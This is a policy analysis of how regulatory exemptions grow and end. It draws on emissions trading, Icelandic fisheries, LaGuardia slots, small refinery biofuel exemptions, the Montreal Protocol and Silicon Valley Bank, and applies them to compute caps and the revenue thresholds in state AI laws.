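Even when a rule adds up computing correctly, two companies may stay under its threshold if each can claim half the total. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover ordinary subsidiaries by counting affiliates' revenue. Casper and colleagues go further for compute and cost by treating companies that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer, even if neither owns the other.

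The difficult cases involve informal ties between firms. A large company might supply most of a small laboratory's money and chips and have first use of its models, but own less than half of its shares. A test based only on share ownership would probably treat them as separate. Under a test modelled on the FCC's, the regulator would examine the contracts to determine who can stop a training run, who chooses the research and who benefits from the result.

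A case-by-case test like the FCC's is slower and less predictable. A start-up negotiating with an investor would want to know in advance whether the deal would end its exemption, and it can't always tell. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and ruling on proposed agreements before the companies sign them, which would require far fewer staff than seven years of litigation.

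### Whether AI developers already bunch

No published study appears to show AI developers bunching just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but this is only weak evidence that they don't. The French study covered about 200,000 manufacturers, whereas only a handful of AI models have passed 10^26. Many leading developers also no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

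Errors in those estimates could easily hide a cluster. When Garicano and colleagues simulated their French data with larger measurement errors, typically a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the 50-employee rule became almost impossible to see. An outside estimate of an AI model's training compute can be off by at least that much, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might appear in a database at 1.4 × 10^26.

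Developers also have fairly little reason so far to bunch just below the thresholds. Few companies would accept a worse model just to avoid the light duties that California places on smaller frontier developers. Crossing the revenue threshold brings heavier duties, but a company would have to turn away customers to stay below it, and a fast-growing one might pass it within months. Under a cap, exempt developers could train models that their competitors couldn't, so developers would probably try much harder to stay exempt.

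Regulators won't notice developers staying just below a threshold if they collect information only from those above it. Wollmann could study the mergers that companies stopped reporting because he had records of more than 57,000 deals, while the authorities had received only 31,464 notifications. For AI, a law could require developers well below the main threshold, say from a tenth of it upwards, to report their training compute in one line. This would take them very little effort and would let the regulator see whether models were clustering just under the threshold.

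## How exempt activity counts against a cap

Once a regulator knows how much exempt actors are doing, it has to decide whether any of that activity counts towards the cap. This can matter more than who qualifies for the exemption. If exempt activity isn't counted, even a narrow exemption can eventually let total activity exceed the cap, whereas a generous one cannot if the activity is deducted from a fixed total. Under the Diffusion rule, for example, small chip orders did not count against national quotas.

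### Three ways to count

Suppose a law caps total activity at *K* units a year, such as tonnes of fish or operations of training compute. Covered actors account for *C* units and exempt actors for *E*.

The simplest exemption doesn't count exempt activity, *E*, against the cap, *K*. Covered actors can still use all of *K*, so the total can reach *K* + *E*, and the law doesn't limit *E*.

If *R* units of a cap of *K* are reserved for newcomers, covered actors share the remaining *K* − *R* and newcomers together have to stop at *R*, so the total can't exceed *K*.

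The regulator can also leave exempt actors unrestricted and deduct their activity from covered actors' allowance, so that *C* = *K* − *E*. This holds the total at *K* too, but covered actors have to reduce their activity as exempt activity grows.

Suppose a cap is set at 100, and exempt activity that does not count toward it starts at 3 and grows by 25% a year. The total after *t* years is then 100 + 3 × 1.25^*t*, which is about 109 after five years and 128 after ten. Exempt activity alone passes 100 during the sixteenth year.

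| Annual growth of exempt activity | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 108 |
| 25% | 109 | 128 |
| 50% | 123 | 273 |

The growth rate of exempt activity affects the ten-year total much more than its starting size does. Doubling the starting size from 3 to 6 raises the total from 128 to 156, while doubling the growth rate from 25% to 50% raises it to 273. Legislators usually know the starting size when they write an exemption but have to guess the growth rate.

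A reserve of 5 units would stop this growth in the third year. Newcomers would then have to wait or, if the law allowed trading, buy room from covered actors. With deductions, newcomers could keep growing, but covered actors would fall from 97 units to 72 in ten years and to zero before the end of the sixteenth. Covered actors would presumably get the law changed long before then.

Deductions also depend on a forecast, because the regulator has to set this year's allowances before it knows what exempt actors will do. If it expects *F* units and they do *E*, the total is *K* + *E* − *F*. The regulator could use the average of the past three years as its forecast, but when activity grows by 25% a year, that average is only about 65% of the coming year's figure. In the tenth year of the example, the regulator would deduct 18 units when exempt actors did 28, so the total would be 110, still far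 below the 128 it would reach with no deduction.

Outsourcing also adds to the total. If a covered company moves 5 units of its work to an exempt partner, it can use the 5 units this frees under the cap for other work, so the total rises by 5 unless the regulator counts the partner's work.

This arithmetic measures activity and doesn't establish whether the harm from AI adds up across developers, as the harm from emissions does.

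### The European Union's reserve for new entrants

The EU Emissions Trading System makes factories, power stations and airlines hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU caps the number of allowances, gives some away and sells the rest. Companies can trade them.

For 2013 to 2020, the EU's emissions trading directive set aside 5% of all allowances, about 780 million, for new entrants. The EU sold 300 million of these to pay for renewable energy and carbon capture projects, which left about 480 million. New factories and existing ones that had expanded substantially could apply for free allowances from this reserve, and the EU granted them in order of application. Electricity generation didn't qualify. Entrants claimed well under half of the 480 million. The reserve for 2021 to 2030 started at roughly 330 million allowances.

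European Commission figures for the supply of allowances include those from the reserve, as part of the 9.2 billion that the EU gave out free between 2013 and 2025. If a new steelworks gets a million free allowances and emits a million tonnes, the cap already includes those tonnes.

The steelworks needs an allowance for every tonne it emits, like everyone else, so it isn't exempt in the usual sense. It could also enter without the reserve by buying allowances from other companies. The reserve's main effect is therefore to shift the cost from the steelworks to existing companies and governments, because the EU could otherwise have given those allowances to the companies or sold them on the governments' behalf.

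The reserve may be further from an ideal exemption than it looks, because free allowances can also distort investment. Ellerman (2008), in *New entrant and closure provisions*, studied two rules that were common across the system and new to emissions trading. One gave free allowances to new plants, and the other took them away from plants that closed.

Free allowances shouldn't affect a company's decisions if it keeps them whatever it does. The company can sell the allowances if it closes a plant, so it will run the plant only if that is worth more than selling them. If the company gets the allowances only for opening a plant or keeping one open, they become a subsidy for having plants. Suppose a new factory would cost €100 million and earn €90 million over its life. Nobody would build it, but €15 million of free allowances would make it profitable. An old factory that loses €2 million a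 year should close, but its owner will keep it open if closing means giving up allowances worth €3 million a year.

Ellerman concludes that the main effect is too much capacity, which lowers the price of the factories' products and increases output. Total emissions can't rise under a fixed cap, so if the extra factories need more allowances than the production they displace, allowance prices rise for everyone.

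The subsidy could be large. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* compared what two hypothetical energy plants would receive in different EU countries during the system's first two phases. It found that a year's free allowances were worth about as much as a new plant's fixed investment costs (presumably annual). It recommended that Nordic countries give no free allowances to new entrants in the energy sector. Electricity generation was later excluded from the reserve, a step in the same direction.

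An AI reserve could cause the same problem. If a start-up received free compute permits for opening a laboratory and lost them on closing it, investors would fund some laboratories mainly for the permits. Selling the reserved permits at a modest discount would reduce this incentive and still leave newcomers some room under the cap.

### Iceland's small boats

In 1976 Iceland set overall catch quotas for cod and other fish that live near the seabed. These proved hard to uphold, so the next year it also limited the days each vessel could fish. A deep-sea trawler could fish for cod on 323 days in 1977. But new vessels could join, so the fleet kept growing and the government had to cut the number of days from year to year, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A cap on each AI developer would have the same weakness if the number of developers were not capped.

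In 1984 the government gave larger vessels individual quotas, each a share of the total allowable catch. Boats under 10 tonnes stayed outside this system. They shared an allowance of 8,300 tonnes of cod and almost nothing of other species, according to ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports small-scale fishing communities.

A group allowance works as a reserve only if the boats have to stop fishing when they reach it. Without individual quotas, an owner who held back left more fish for the others, and an owner could expand by buying another small boat. The small-boat fleet grew and its share of the total catch rose, while most of the restraint fell on the larger vessels.

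ICSF reports that small boats have more recently caught 80,000 to 85,000 tonnes of groundfish a year, over 20% of the allowable catch of the main species. At face value, this is a tenfold rise from 1984, but the 1984 figure was an allowance and covered only cod. If the rise took about 30 years, it averaged 8% a year, and it was probably faster while the boats were outside the quota system.

Larger vessels could also fish outside the quotas. Parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary records, explains that they could leave the quota system for limits on fishing effort and later come back with new shares. The Fisheries Management Act of 1990 removed that option. The testimony also describes fishing far beyond the levels that scientists recommended, but because larger vessels had their own way out of the quotas, it is hard to say how much of the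 overfishing was due to the exemption.

Iceland closed the exemption in stages. Boats over six tonnes were in the quota system by 2001, according to the same testimony, and most of the smaller ones by 2003. ICSF gives much of the credit for the small boats' present share to the association their owners founded. The extra catch had hurt the fish stocks and the owners of the larger vessels, who remained worse off after the exemption closed because the small boats kept a much bigger share of the total than they had started with.

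If an AI law exempted small developers now and later gave them permits in proportion to their past compute, developers who expected this would have an incentive to use as much compute as possible during the exemption. Basing the permits on their activity before the exemption began would remove that incentive.

### LaGuardia in 2000

For decades, a federal rule limited the number of flights per hour at LaGuardia, a crowded airport in New York. Airlines needed a slot for each takeoff or landing. AIR-21, which became law in April 2000, was to phase out this limit and immediately exempt two kinds of flight from it.

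One exemption was for new entrants and "limited incumbents", airlines that had few slots. The other was for flights to smaller airports on aircraft with fewer than 71 seats. An airline had to show that its flights would add to or improve existing service. If it met the conditions, the government had to grant the exemption, according to a 2001 notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA (2001)). Congress did not limit the number of exemptions.

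The exemption for small aircraft was open to airlines of any size. Lewis reported on the aviation news site FlightGlobal that Continental Express had applied for 146 slots to serve 22 new destinations before Clinton signed the bill, and that Delta was also moving quickly. The provision was meant to help small communities, but it was also very useful to some of the country's biggest airlines because they already had the aircraft and crews to use it.

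The FAA (2008) later wrote that the number of exempt flights soared during 2000 and caused gridlock. In September, LaGuardia accounted for 25% of all U.S. flight delays, up from 10% a year earlier, according to figures published by the pilots' association AOPA.

Delays grew so quickly partly because the airport was already close to its runway capacity. Suppose an airport can handle 75 flights an hour and airlines schedule 80. The backlog grows by five flights an hour, so after six hours 30 flights are waiting and a new arrival has to wait 24 minutes, although the schedule is only 7% over capacity. By contrast, a tonne of emissions above the cap does about as much harm as the tonne before it.

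The Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, tried to impose a moratorium on new flights and asked the FAA for help. In November the FAA announced in *High Density Airports; Notice of Lottery of Slot Exemptions at LaGuardia Airport* (2000) that a lottery was necessary to deal with the delays. On 4 December the agency capped slot exemptions at 159 a day and allocated them by lottery. According to a later FAA notice (2005), 79 went to flights serving small communities and 80 to new entrants and limited incumbents.

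The airport and the FAA agreed to cancel more than 200 peak-hour exemptions, FlightGlobal reported. Together with the 159 that remained, this suggests that airlines had obtained at least 350 slots in about eight months, though they may not have started using all of them. In the lottery, airlines that asked for fewer than 20 slots got all of them, while Delta Connection, US Airways Express, Continental Express and American Eagle had to cut back.

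The FAA could act this quickly because AIR-21 preserved the agency's general authority over safety and the movement of air traffic. Otherwise Congress would have had to amend a law it had passed only months earlier, and the airlines already using the exemptions would probably have lobbied against any change. An AI law with an uncapped exemption could give the regulator a similar power to limit the exempt total in an emergency.

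The exemption caused delays for passengers and airlines, including airlines that had no exempt flights. The lottery shifted some of that burden to the airlines that lost slots and the towns they had planned to serve. The lottery was meant to be temporary. In June 2001 the FAA (2001) asked for comments on other ways to manage demand at the airport, and in August it held a second lottery to redistribute exemptions that airlines had returned.

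### Small refineries and the biofuel requirement

The US Renewable Fuel Standard sets a minimum instead of a cap. Refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must supply a set amount of renewable fuel, such as ethanol from maize, or buy credits from companies that have supplied more than their share. Each credit represents a gallon of ethanol or its equivalent. An exemption lowers the total instead of raising it, as an exemption from a cap would, but the accounting is otherwise the same.

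A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. In 2019, 53 of the country's 132 refineries were small, and together they had about 12% of total capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*. The limit applies to each refinery, regardless of who owns it. BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners* reports that plants belonging to Marathon Petroleum and Chevron were among those exempt for 2025.

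Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. Since then, each has had to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption every year and show that complying would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship", a term the law does not define. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) explains that only refineries that received the original exemption may apply. A company therefore can't become eligible by building a new small refinery.

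Even so, the exempted volume rose almost tenfold in four years, from 190 million credits for 2013 to 1.82 billion for 2017, according to a chart in *Small Refinery Exemptions (SREs) under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2025), a leaflet by the biofuel trade group Growth Energy. The exempted share of the total requirement rose from roughly 1% to 9%.

Most of this growth came from easier conditions for exemption, and little of it from refineries expanding. The Department of Energy scores each applicant on two measures: whether the requirement affects the refinery disproportionately and whether it threatens the refinery's viability. A refinery originally had to exceed the threshold on both to qualify. In late 2015 Congress told the department to recommend a 50% exemption for refineries that exceeded either one, and EPA then began granting full exemptions when the department had recommended only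 half. The number of exempt refineries rose from seven for 2015 to 35 for 2017.

In 2022, EPA instead denied 105 petitions on the grounds that all refineries pass the cost of credits on to their customers, so none suffers hardship because of the programme. A federal appeals court threw out these denials in 2024, partly because the evidence didn't show that small refineries fully recovered their costs. In August 2025, EPA (2025) decided 175 petitions at once, some for years as far back as 2016, and exempted 5.34 billion credits.

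EPA (2025) exempted another 740 million credits in November, and EPA (2026) exempted a further 160 million on 3 August. EPA's decisions for 2025, issued at the end of August, exempted 1.76 billion credits for 29 refineries. The table adds the later decisions to Growth Energy's figures.

| Compliance year | Credits exempted (millions) | Did other refiners make up the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 190 | No |
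| 2014 | 210 | No |
| 2015 | 290 | No |
| 2016 | 790 | No |
| 2017 | 1,820 | No |
| 2018 | 1,450 | No |
| 2019 | 1,460 | No |
| 2020 | 770 | Not in the 2026 reallocation |
| 2021 | 1,060 | Not in the 2026 reallocation |
| 2022 | 830 | Not in the 2026 reallocation |
| 2023 | 930 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,150 | 70% of the amount exempted by March 2026 |
| 2025 | 1,760 | 70% of the 990 million forecast; EPA has proposed adding more |

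Other refiners make up the loss only if EPA accounts for the exemptions when it sets each year's percentage. EPA calculates that percentage by dividing the required amount of renewable fuel by the petrol and diesel it expects non-exempt companies to sell. If the requirement is 20 billion gallons and EPA expects those companies to sell 200 billion gallons, the percentage is 10%. If EPA then exempts refineries that sell 10 billion gallons, the other companies still owe 10% of 190 billion, or 19 billion gallons, which is 1 billion short of the requirement. If EPA had known about the exemptions beforehand, it would have set the percentage at about 10.5% and kept the total at 20 billion.

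For years EPA included only the exemptions it had already granted when it set the percentage, and it granted most of them afterwards. In 2020 it switched to forecasting exemptions from the average of the previous three years. Before that, "all SREs had the result of reducing volumes", according to the press release in which EPA (2026) announced its August decisions. (SREs are small refinery exemptions.)

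Forecasts helped but didn't solve the problem. EPA expected to exempt 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 1.76 billion, because more refineries applied and their finances had changed. The forecast was 44% too low. If exemptions were growing by 25% a year, using the average of the previous three years would produce a somewhat smaller error.

EPA has also started requiring other refiners to make up for past exemptions. Its rule of March 2026 added 70% of the exempted volumes for 2023 to 2025 to the requirements for 2026 and 2027. According to EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026), this adds 0.99 billion credits in 2026 and 1.04 billion in 2027, about 4% each year. Refiners carry spare credits from one year to the next, and the text of the rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), explains that EPA stopped at 70% to leave enough of them for the market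 to work smoothly.

Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) reports that this rule relied on the forecast of 990 million for 2025, and that EPA had said it wouldn't adjust the reallocation later. EPA reversed that position when the actual figure was 770 million higher. In October it proposed a full reallocation, either split between 2026 and 2027 or entirely in 2027, with comments due by 4 December. BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) describes this as moving all 1.76 billion credits, but in August EPA had promised to move only the difference between the forecast and the actual figure.

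Until 2020, biofuel producers and farmers bore most of the cost of the exemptions, if the exemptions reduced demand for biofuel at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress and some companies maintain they had no direct effect on demand. With reallocation, the other refiners bear the cost and probably pass it on to their customers. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, objects that this rewards exempt refineries at the expense of the majority (quoted in Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*). The price of an ethanol credit rose 16% after the August decisions. Larger exemptions would normally reduce demand for credits and lower the price, so traders probably expected the reallocation.

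The refiners have a fair complaint about timing. A company that planned its 2026 purchases around one percentage could learn after the year ended that it owed more. A reserve would have avoided this by setting the exempt amount in advance, but EPA would then have had to deny exemptions to some refineries that proved hardship.

### Who paid and what stopped the growth

| Case | How exempt activity counted | Who bore the cost | Growth | What stopped it |
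|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reserve | Inside the cap | Existing companies and governments | Slow; entrants used less than half of the reserve for 2013 to 2020 | Too few applicants to reach the limit |
| Icelandic boats | Against a group allowance that didn't bind each boat | Larger vessels and fish stocks | Roughly tenfold in about 30 years | Individual quotas, mostly by 2003 |
| LaGuardia | Outside the limit | Passengers and other airlines | At least 350 slots in about eight months | A cap of 159 and a lottery |
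| Small refineries | Uncounted at first, then partly made up by others | Biofuel producers, later other refiners | 76% a year from 2013 to 2017 | A fixed list of eligible refineries |

Exempt activity grew fastest at LaGuardia, where large companies could move equipment they already owned into the exempt range. Icelandic owners had to buy boats, which took longer. Exempt AI activity could grow at either pace. A new laboratory needs time to raise money and obtain chips, but if an exemption applied to small training projects regardless of who ran them, the largest developers could start using it immediately.

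The refinery exemption also grew quickly, but the exempt volume can't go much higher than it did in 2017. The eligible refineries have only about 12% of the country's capacity, and no new ones can join them. A closed list is a poor model for an exemption meant to help new AI developers enter the field. It would suit an exemption for existing academic laboratories much better.

In Iceland and at LaGuardia, growth slowed only after the government limited the exempt group itself, and by then people had already bought boats or scheduled flights. The EU set its limit in advance and never needed to enforce it, because so few entrants applied. This is some evidence that a reserve needn't shut newcomers out, although EU newcomers could also buy allowances on the market, and demand from new factories was weak for much of the 2010s.

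### Where an exemption did little harm

The refinery exemption was fairly harmless in its early years. From 2013 to 2015 EPA exempted seven or eight refineries a year, and the exempted volume never exceeded 2% of the total requirement. Nobody made up the shortfall, but it was smaller than the ordinary error in forecasting national fuel use. If EPA had kept the original hardship test, how it accounted for exempted fuel might never have mattered.

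Many of the exemptions that EPA granted in August 2025 also did little damage, even though they totaled 5.34 billion credits. Refineries that had already complied got their old credits back, but a credit is valid only for the year it is created and the next. Credits from before 2023 had expired, so the refineries couldn't use them to avoid buying biofuel. Only about 1.4 billion of the credits belonged to 2023 and 2024. The Renewable Fuels Association (2025), an ethanol trade group that doubts whether the exemptions were justified, said that EPA's approach appeared reasonable and should not reduce actual use of renewable fuel.

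Those late exemptions were harmless because the biofuel was already in people's fuel tanks and the returned credits couldn't replace any more of it. A permit to train an AI model could expire in the same way, which would stop exempt developers from saving several years of unused compute for one very large run.

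## How exemptions end

An exemption can end on a fixed date, after a review, when the exempt developer passes a size limit, or when a regulator decides to end it.

A fixed end date lets companies plan, but legislators have to choose it before they know how fast exempt activity will grow, and the exempt group has an incentive to lobby for an extension. Congress's blanket exemption for small refineries expired in 2011, yet 29 refineries won hardship exemptions for 2025. A size limit ends each company's exemption when the company outgrows it. This works only if someone measures size promptly and honestly, and companies can stay just below the limit, as French firms at least claimed to do at 49 employees. A review lets officials use what they have learned since the law passed, but it changes nothing if the legislature ignores their advice. A regulator with the power to end an exemption can act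 quickly if it is willing to, as the FAA did at LaGuardia.

### Ten years for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most importantly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. Industrialised countries made most CFCs, and developing countries did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that others had caused.

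Under the compromise in *Article 5*, the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person could delay its compliance by ten years. During the delay, its use could not exceed that level.

That ceiling was far above what developing countries used. Roughly four billion people lived in them in 1990, so together they could have used 1.2 million tonnes a year, about as much as the whole world used in 1986. Their CFC output rose in the early years of the delay. From 1995 to 1997, China made about 47,000 tonnes a year and India about 23,000. Developing countries together made somewhat more than 100,000 tonnes a year, or about a tenth of what the world had produced in 1986. Industrialised countries had to stop almost all production by 1996, so the exemption offset only a small part of the reduction.

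The exemption ended in steps. Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and stop in 2010. Industrialised countries had to freeze theirs in 1989 and stop in 1996, so the first step came ten years later for developing countries and the last came 14 years later. The gap widened because governments agreed in 1992 to bring the industrialised countries' final date forward from 2000 to 1996. A review in 1995 could have shortened the delay for developing countries, but it kept the ten years, counted from 2000.

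The freeze level was poorly designed. It was set at a country's average CFC use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Those years fell within the exemption, so a country that used more CFCs then could also use more until 2010. Governments repeated this in 2007 with one group of CFC substitutes, when they chose 2009 and 2010 as the base years for developing countries. That gave factories two years' notice that higher output would lead to a higher limit.

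Money did a lot to make the end date credible. Industrialised countries paid into a Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, which had spent more than $2 billion by 2010 on converting factories and training officials. The Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. According to UNEP's text, developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help. If inadequate funding left a country unable to comply, it could notify the others, which then had to meet to discuss the problem before they could start non-compliance proceedings against it. The deadline was therefore firm only if the richer countries paid, and they mostly did. China stopped making CFCs in 2007, apart from small amounts for medical inhalers, and by 2010 developing countries reported almost no production.

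A government could copy this for AI by paying for exempt developers' safety tests and first audits. When the exemption was due to end, those developers would find it much harder to argue that they couldn't afford to comply.

### The CFC-11 emissions came later

The treaty's best-known violation happened after the exemption had ended. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, when they should have been falling. The next year Matthew Rigby, of the University of Bristol, and colleagues traced 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China closed illegal plants, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level.

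No exemption covered this production, so it isn't evidence that the ten-year delay was too generous. The most likely motive was price, because CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitute, which had itself come under limits. The production does show that ending an exemption changes only what is legal. Foam manufacturers still wanted a cheap chemical, and people still knew how to make CFC-11.

A developer that lost its exemption from a cap on training would still have its chips, its staff and the models it had trained while exempt. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer could keep selling those models or use them to build new ones. If it could, the exemption's effects would last well beyond its end date.

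### Silicon Valley Bank

The United States regulates banks more strictly as they grow. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but allowed the Fed to apply the standards from $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed did so, with lighter requirements for banks at the lower end of that range. It had also raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank teams from $50 billion to $100 billion.

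Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had more than $100 billion in assets by the end of 2020, but the Fed's test uses a four-quarter average, which did not pass $100 billion until June 2021.

The stress-test rules added further delays. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank that crossed the threshold by 30 September had to comply with them from 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards. For Silicon Valley Bank, that was January 2023. But banks of its size took the test only in even-numbered years, so its first would have been in 2024. Each of these provisions seems reasonable alone, but together they gave the bank more than two years before its first test. It failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew over $40 billion.

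Supervisors were also slow to catch up with the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve's review found that scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, while the bank was growing. When the bank moved to the large-bank programme in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. The new supervisors inherited satisfactory ratings from the bank's years as a smaller institution, which made them reluctant to downgrade it. They also got six more months, until August 2022, to issue their first ratings under the large-bank system. That year, one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

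People still disagree about how much the lighter rules mattered. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review concluded that they had weakened the bank's resilience and made supervisors less assertive. Under the old rules, the bank would have had its first stress test in 2020. It would also have been about $8 billion short of the required liquid assets (those it could quickly turn into cash) in December 2022, and $14 billion short two months later. To comply, it would have had to hold more liquid assets or change its business. The Fed acknowledged that the bank might instead have limited its foreign business to avoid the strictest rules.

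A faster transition alone would have made less difference than this suggests. The Federal Reserve estimated that, throughout its last year, the bank would have met the reduced liquidity requirement due to apply to it in late 2023, so the requirement was too weak to catch the problem. From July 2022, the bank did have to test whether it could survive a sudden loss of funding. It failed repeatedly, and supervisors did not make it fix the shortfall immediately.

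In a second review, the consulting firm Starling puts more blame on the supervisors. It initially found that staff knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, but that a culture of risk aversion held them back, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. It also found that the 2018 changes did not cause the delay. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence because the firm appeared to have close ties to the official who designed the 2019 rules. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the initial findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they may contain little new evidence. The 2023 review is also limited, because the Federal Reserve (2023) wrote it in under seven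 weeks and warned that a longer study might reach different conclusions.

The reviews contradict each other on why supervisors hesitated, but Starling's finding doesn't refute the point about liquid assets. Even if supervisors were timid for reasons unrelated to the 2018 law, the bank could still have been weaker because the law let it hold fewer liquid assets. Rosengren and Comati (2026) trace the bank's poor risk management to before its last year, and argue that US supervision encourages tough action only once risks turn into losses. The lighter rules probably made the failure more likely, but a single bank's failure can't show by how much.

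The inherited ratings may be the most useful detail for AI. A regulator that has seen only a few basic reports from a small developer will know very little about it when it passes the size limit, and will probably assume it is safe. The regulator could avoid this by starting its assessment when the developer reaches, say, half the limit.

### Emerging growth companies

US securities law has an exemption with both a time limit and a size limit. In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress created the status of "emerging growth company" to encourage young companies to sell shares to the public. These companies can provide fewer years of audited accounts, disclose less about executives' pay, and do without an outside auditor's opinion on their financial controls. The status ends at the earliest of four dates:

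- the end of the financial year in which annual revenue reaches a limit, which the regulator adjusts for inflation every five years and which has been $1.235 billion since 2022
- the end of the financial year that follows the fifth anniversary of the company's first public share sale
- the day on which the company has issued more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years
- the day it becomes a "large accelerated filer", which generally requires at least $700 million of its shares to be in public hands.

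A company that sold shares in June 2027, and whose financial year matches the calendar year, would lose the status by the end of 2032 even if it never grew. If it issued $1.1 billion of debt in 2028, it would lose the status at once. Because there are several limits, a company can't easily keep the exemption by managing one number, and once it loses the status, it doesn't get it back. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, a developer's status is decided separately each year, so a developer whose revenue fell from $600 million to $450 million would become a smaller developer again, even if it had the same models.

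The main weakness is that the five years start with the public share sale, so a company can delay them by staying private, and many AI developers are private. An AI law could instead start the period when a developer begins its first training run above the compute threshold. The law would also need to count affiliates' earlier runs, or a developer could restart the period by forming a new company.

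Suppose the exemption ended when a developer reached any one of three limits: two years since that first run, $500 million in revenue over any 12 months, or $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, with billions in funding and little revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year, so it would reach the spending limit in about eight months. The time limit would also end the exemption for a university group that trained one large model and then stopped. That would serve little purpose, so the regulator should be able to grant such groups extensions.

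### A developer that passes $500 million in March

The state laws test a developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year. Illinois also allows a grace period for its audit, with the duty to retain an auditor starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Take a frontier developer that earns a steady $200 million a month during 2027, after a much smaller income in 2026.

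| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2027 | Revenue since January passes $500 million, but the developer still counts as smaller |
| 31 December 2027 | The year ends with revenue of $2.4 billion |
| 1 January 2028 | The developer becomes large in all three states and needs a safety framework |
| 31 March 2028 | The Illinois grace period ends, and the developer must have retained an auditor |
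| Later in 2028 | The auditor reports, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy |

After passing $500 million in revenue, the developer has the lighter duties for nine and a half months and does not need an auditor for a little more than a year. If it keeps earning $200 million a month, by the time it needs an auditor it will have taken in $3 billion since the start of 2027.

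How long a developer stays exempt after its revenue passes $500 million depends on the time of year. A developer that passed the threshold on 30 December would become large two days later, whereas one that passed it in January would wait more than 11 months. Within a year, the developers with the highest revenue pass the threshold earliest, so they stay exempt the longest afterward.

A fast-growing company can take even longer to count as large if its best months fall in two different calendar years. Suppose monthly revenue is $20 million in January 2027 and grows by 10% a month. By September the company's annualized revenue is more than $500 million, but its revenue for all of 2027 is only $428 million. It therefore counts as smaller throughout 2028 and becomes large in January 2029, when its monthly revenue is $197 million, or about $2.4 billion a year.

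Growth of 10% a month is not especially fast by recent standards. Anthropic said its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August and $14 billion in February 2026, an average increase of more than 20% a month. In a conversation published by a16z, Appenzeller and Perault mention a company that reached an annual rate of $500 million in about 15 months. They say California's law would put it in the same category as Google, but that would be true only if it had also trained a frontier model, and only from the January after a calendar year in which it actually received more than $500 million.

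Models have also changed quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A developer that kept to that schedule would release about four models during a year's delay. If it still counted as a smaller developer, it would have to publish only basic facts about each one.

This flaw is tolerable for a reporting duty, since most companies that grow this fast can anticipate crossing the threshold, and some will write a framework early because their customers ask for one. It would be much worse under a cap, because a developer could spend the year doing what the cap was supposed to prevent. At the rated speed used earlier, 17,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, so a developer with that many could finish five such runs in a year.

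Legislators could remove most of the delay by checking at the end of each quarter how much revenue a developer earned over the previous 12 months. The developer in the table would then become large on 31 March 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals also avoid the wait for a new calendar year. The 90 days for finding an auditor are easier to justify, because few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers.

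### Reviewing the thresholds

Even a test that applies promptly doesn't help if its threshold is out of date. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, federal and international thresholds, how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department does not appear to have published any on these definitions by early December 2026.

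Illinois would start its reports later. An earlier version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required an annual report from January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins, that would include any recommended changes to the law. As in California, only the legislature can change the exemption.

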